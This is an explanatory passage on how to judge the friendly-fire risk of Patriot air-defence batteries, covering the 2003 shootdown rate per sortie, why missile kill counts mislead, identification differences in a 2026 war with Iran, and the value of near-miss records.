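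How much a period without shootdowns proves also depends on how many aircraft flew. The 2003 rate was about one shootdown in 20,500 sorties, so it would take around 61,000 comparable sorties without one to show with 95% confidence that the risk had fallen. That assumes the 2003 rate is known exactly, which it isn't. The relevant sorties are those that passed active Patriot batteries with permission to fire. Coalition aircraft have flown in several conflicts since 2003, but nobody has published how many of their sorties did this.

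The number of missiles shot down doesn't measure the risk to friendly aircraft. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command had more than 1,200 kills in the war with Iran, some of them with weapons other than Patriot. Two mistaken shootdowns would equal less than 0.2% of that total, even if the risk to each passing friendly jet were the same as in 2003.

The war with Iran also tested identification under different conditions. Iranian aircraft and drones took part in the attacks on the day the F-15Es were lost, whereas Iraq flew no aircraft in 2003. Crews in 2026 couldn't assume that an aircraft was friendly, but they also faced many more real missiles, so a track displayed as a missile was more likely to be one. A good record in one war wouldn't show how Patriot would perform in the other.

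Records of near misses would be more useful than a count of shootdowns. If the Army compared Patriot's labels with the flight paths of friendly aircraft, it could work out how often the software was wrong and whether an operator, headquarters or a firing restriction had prevented a launch.
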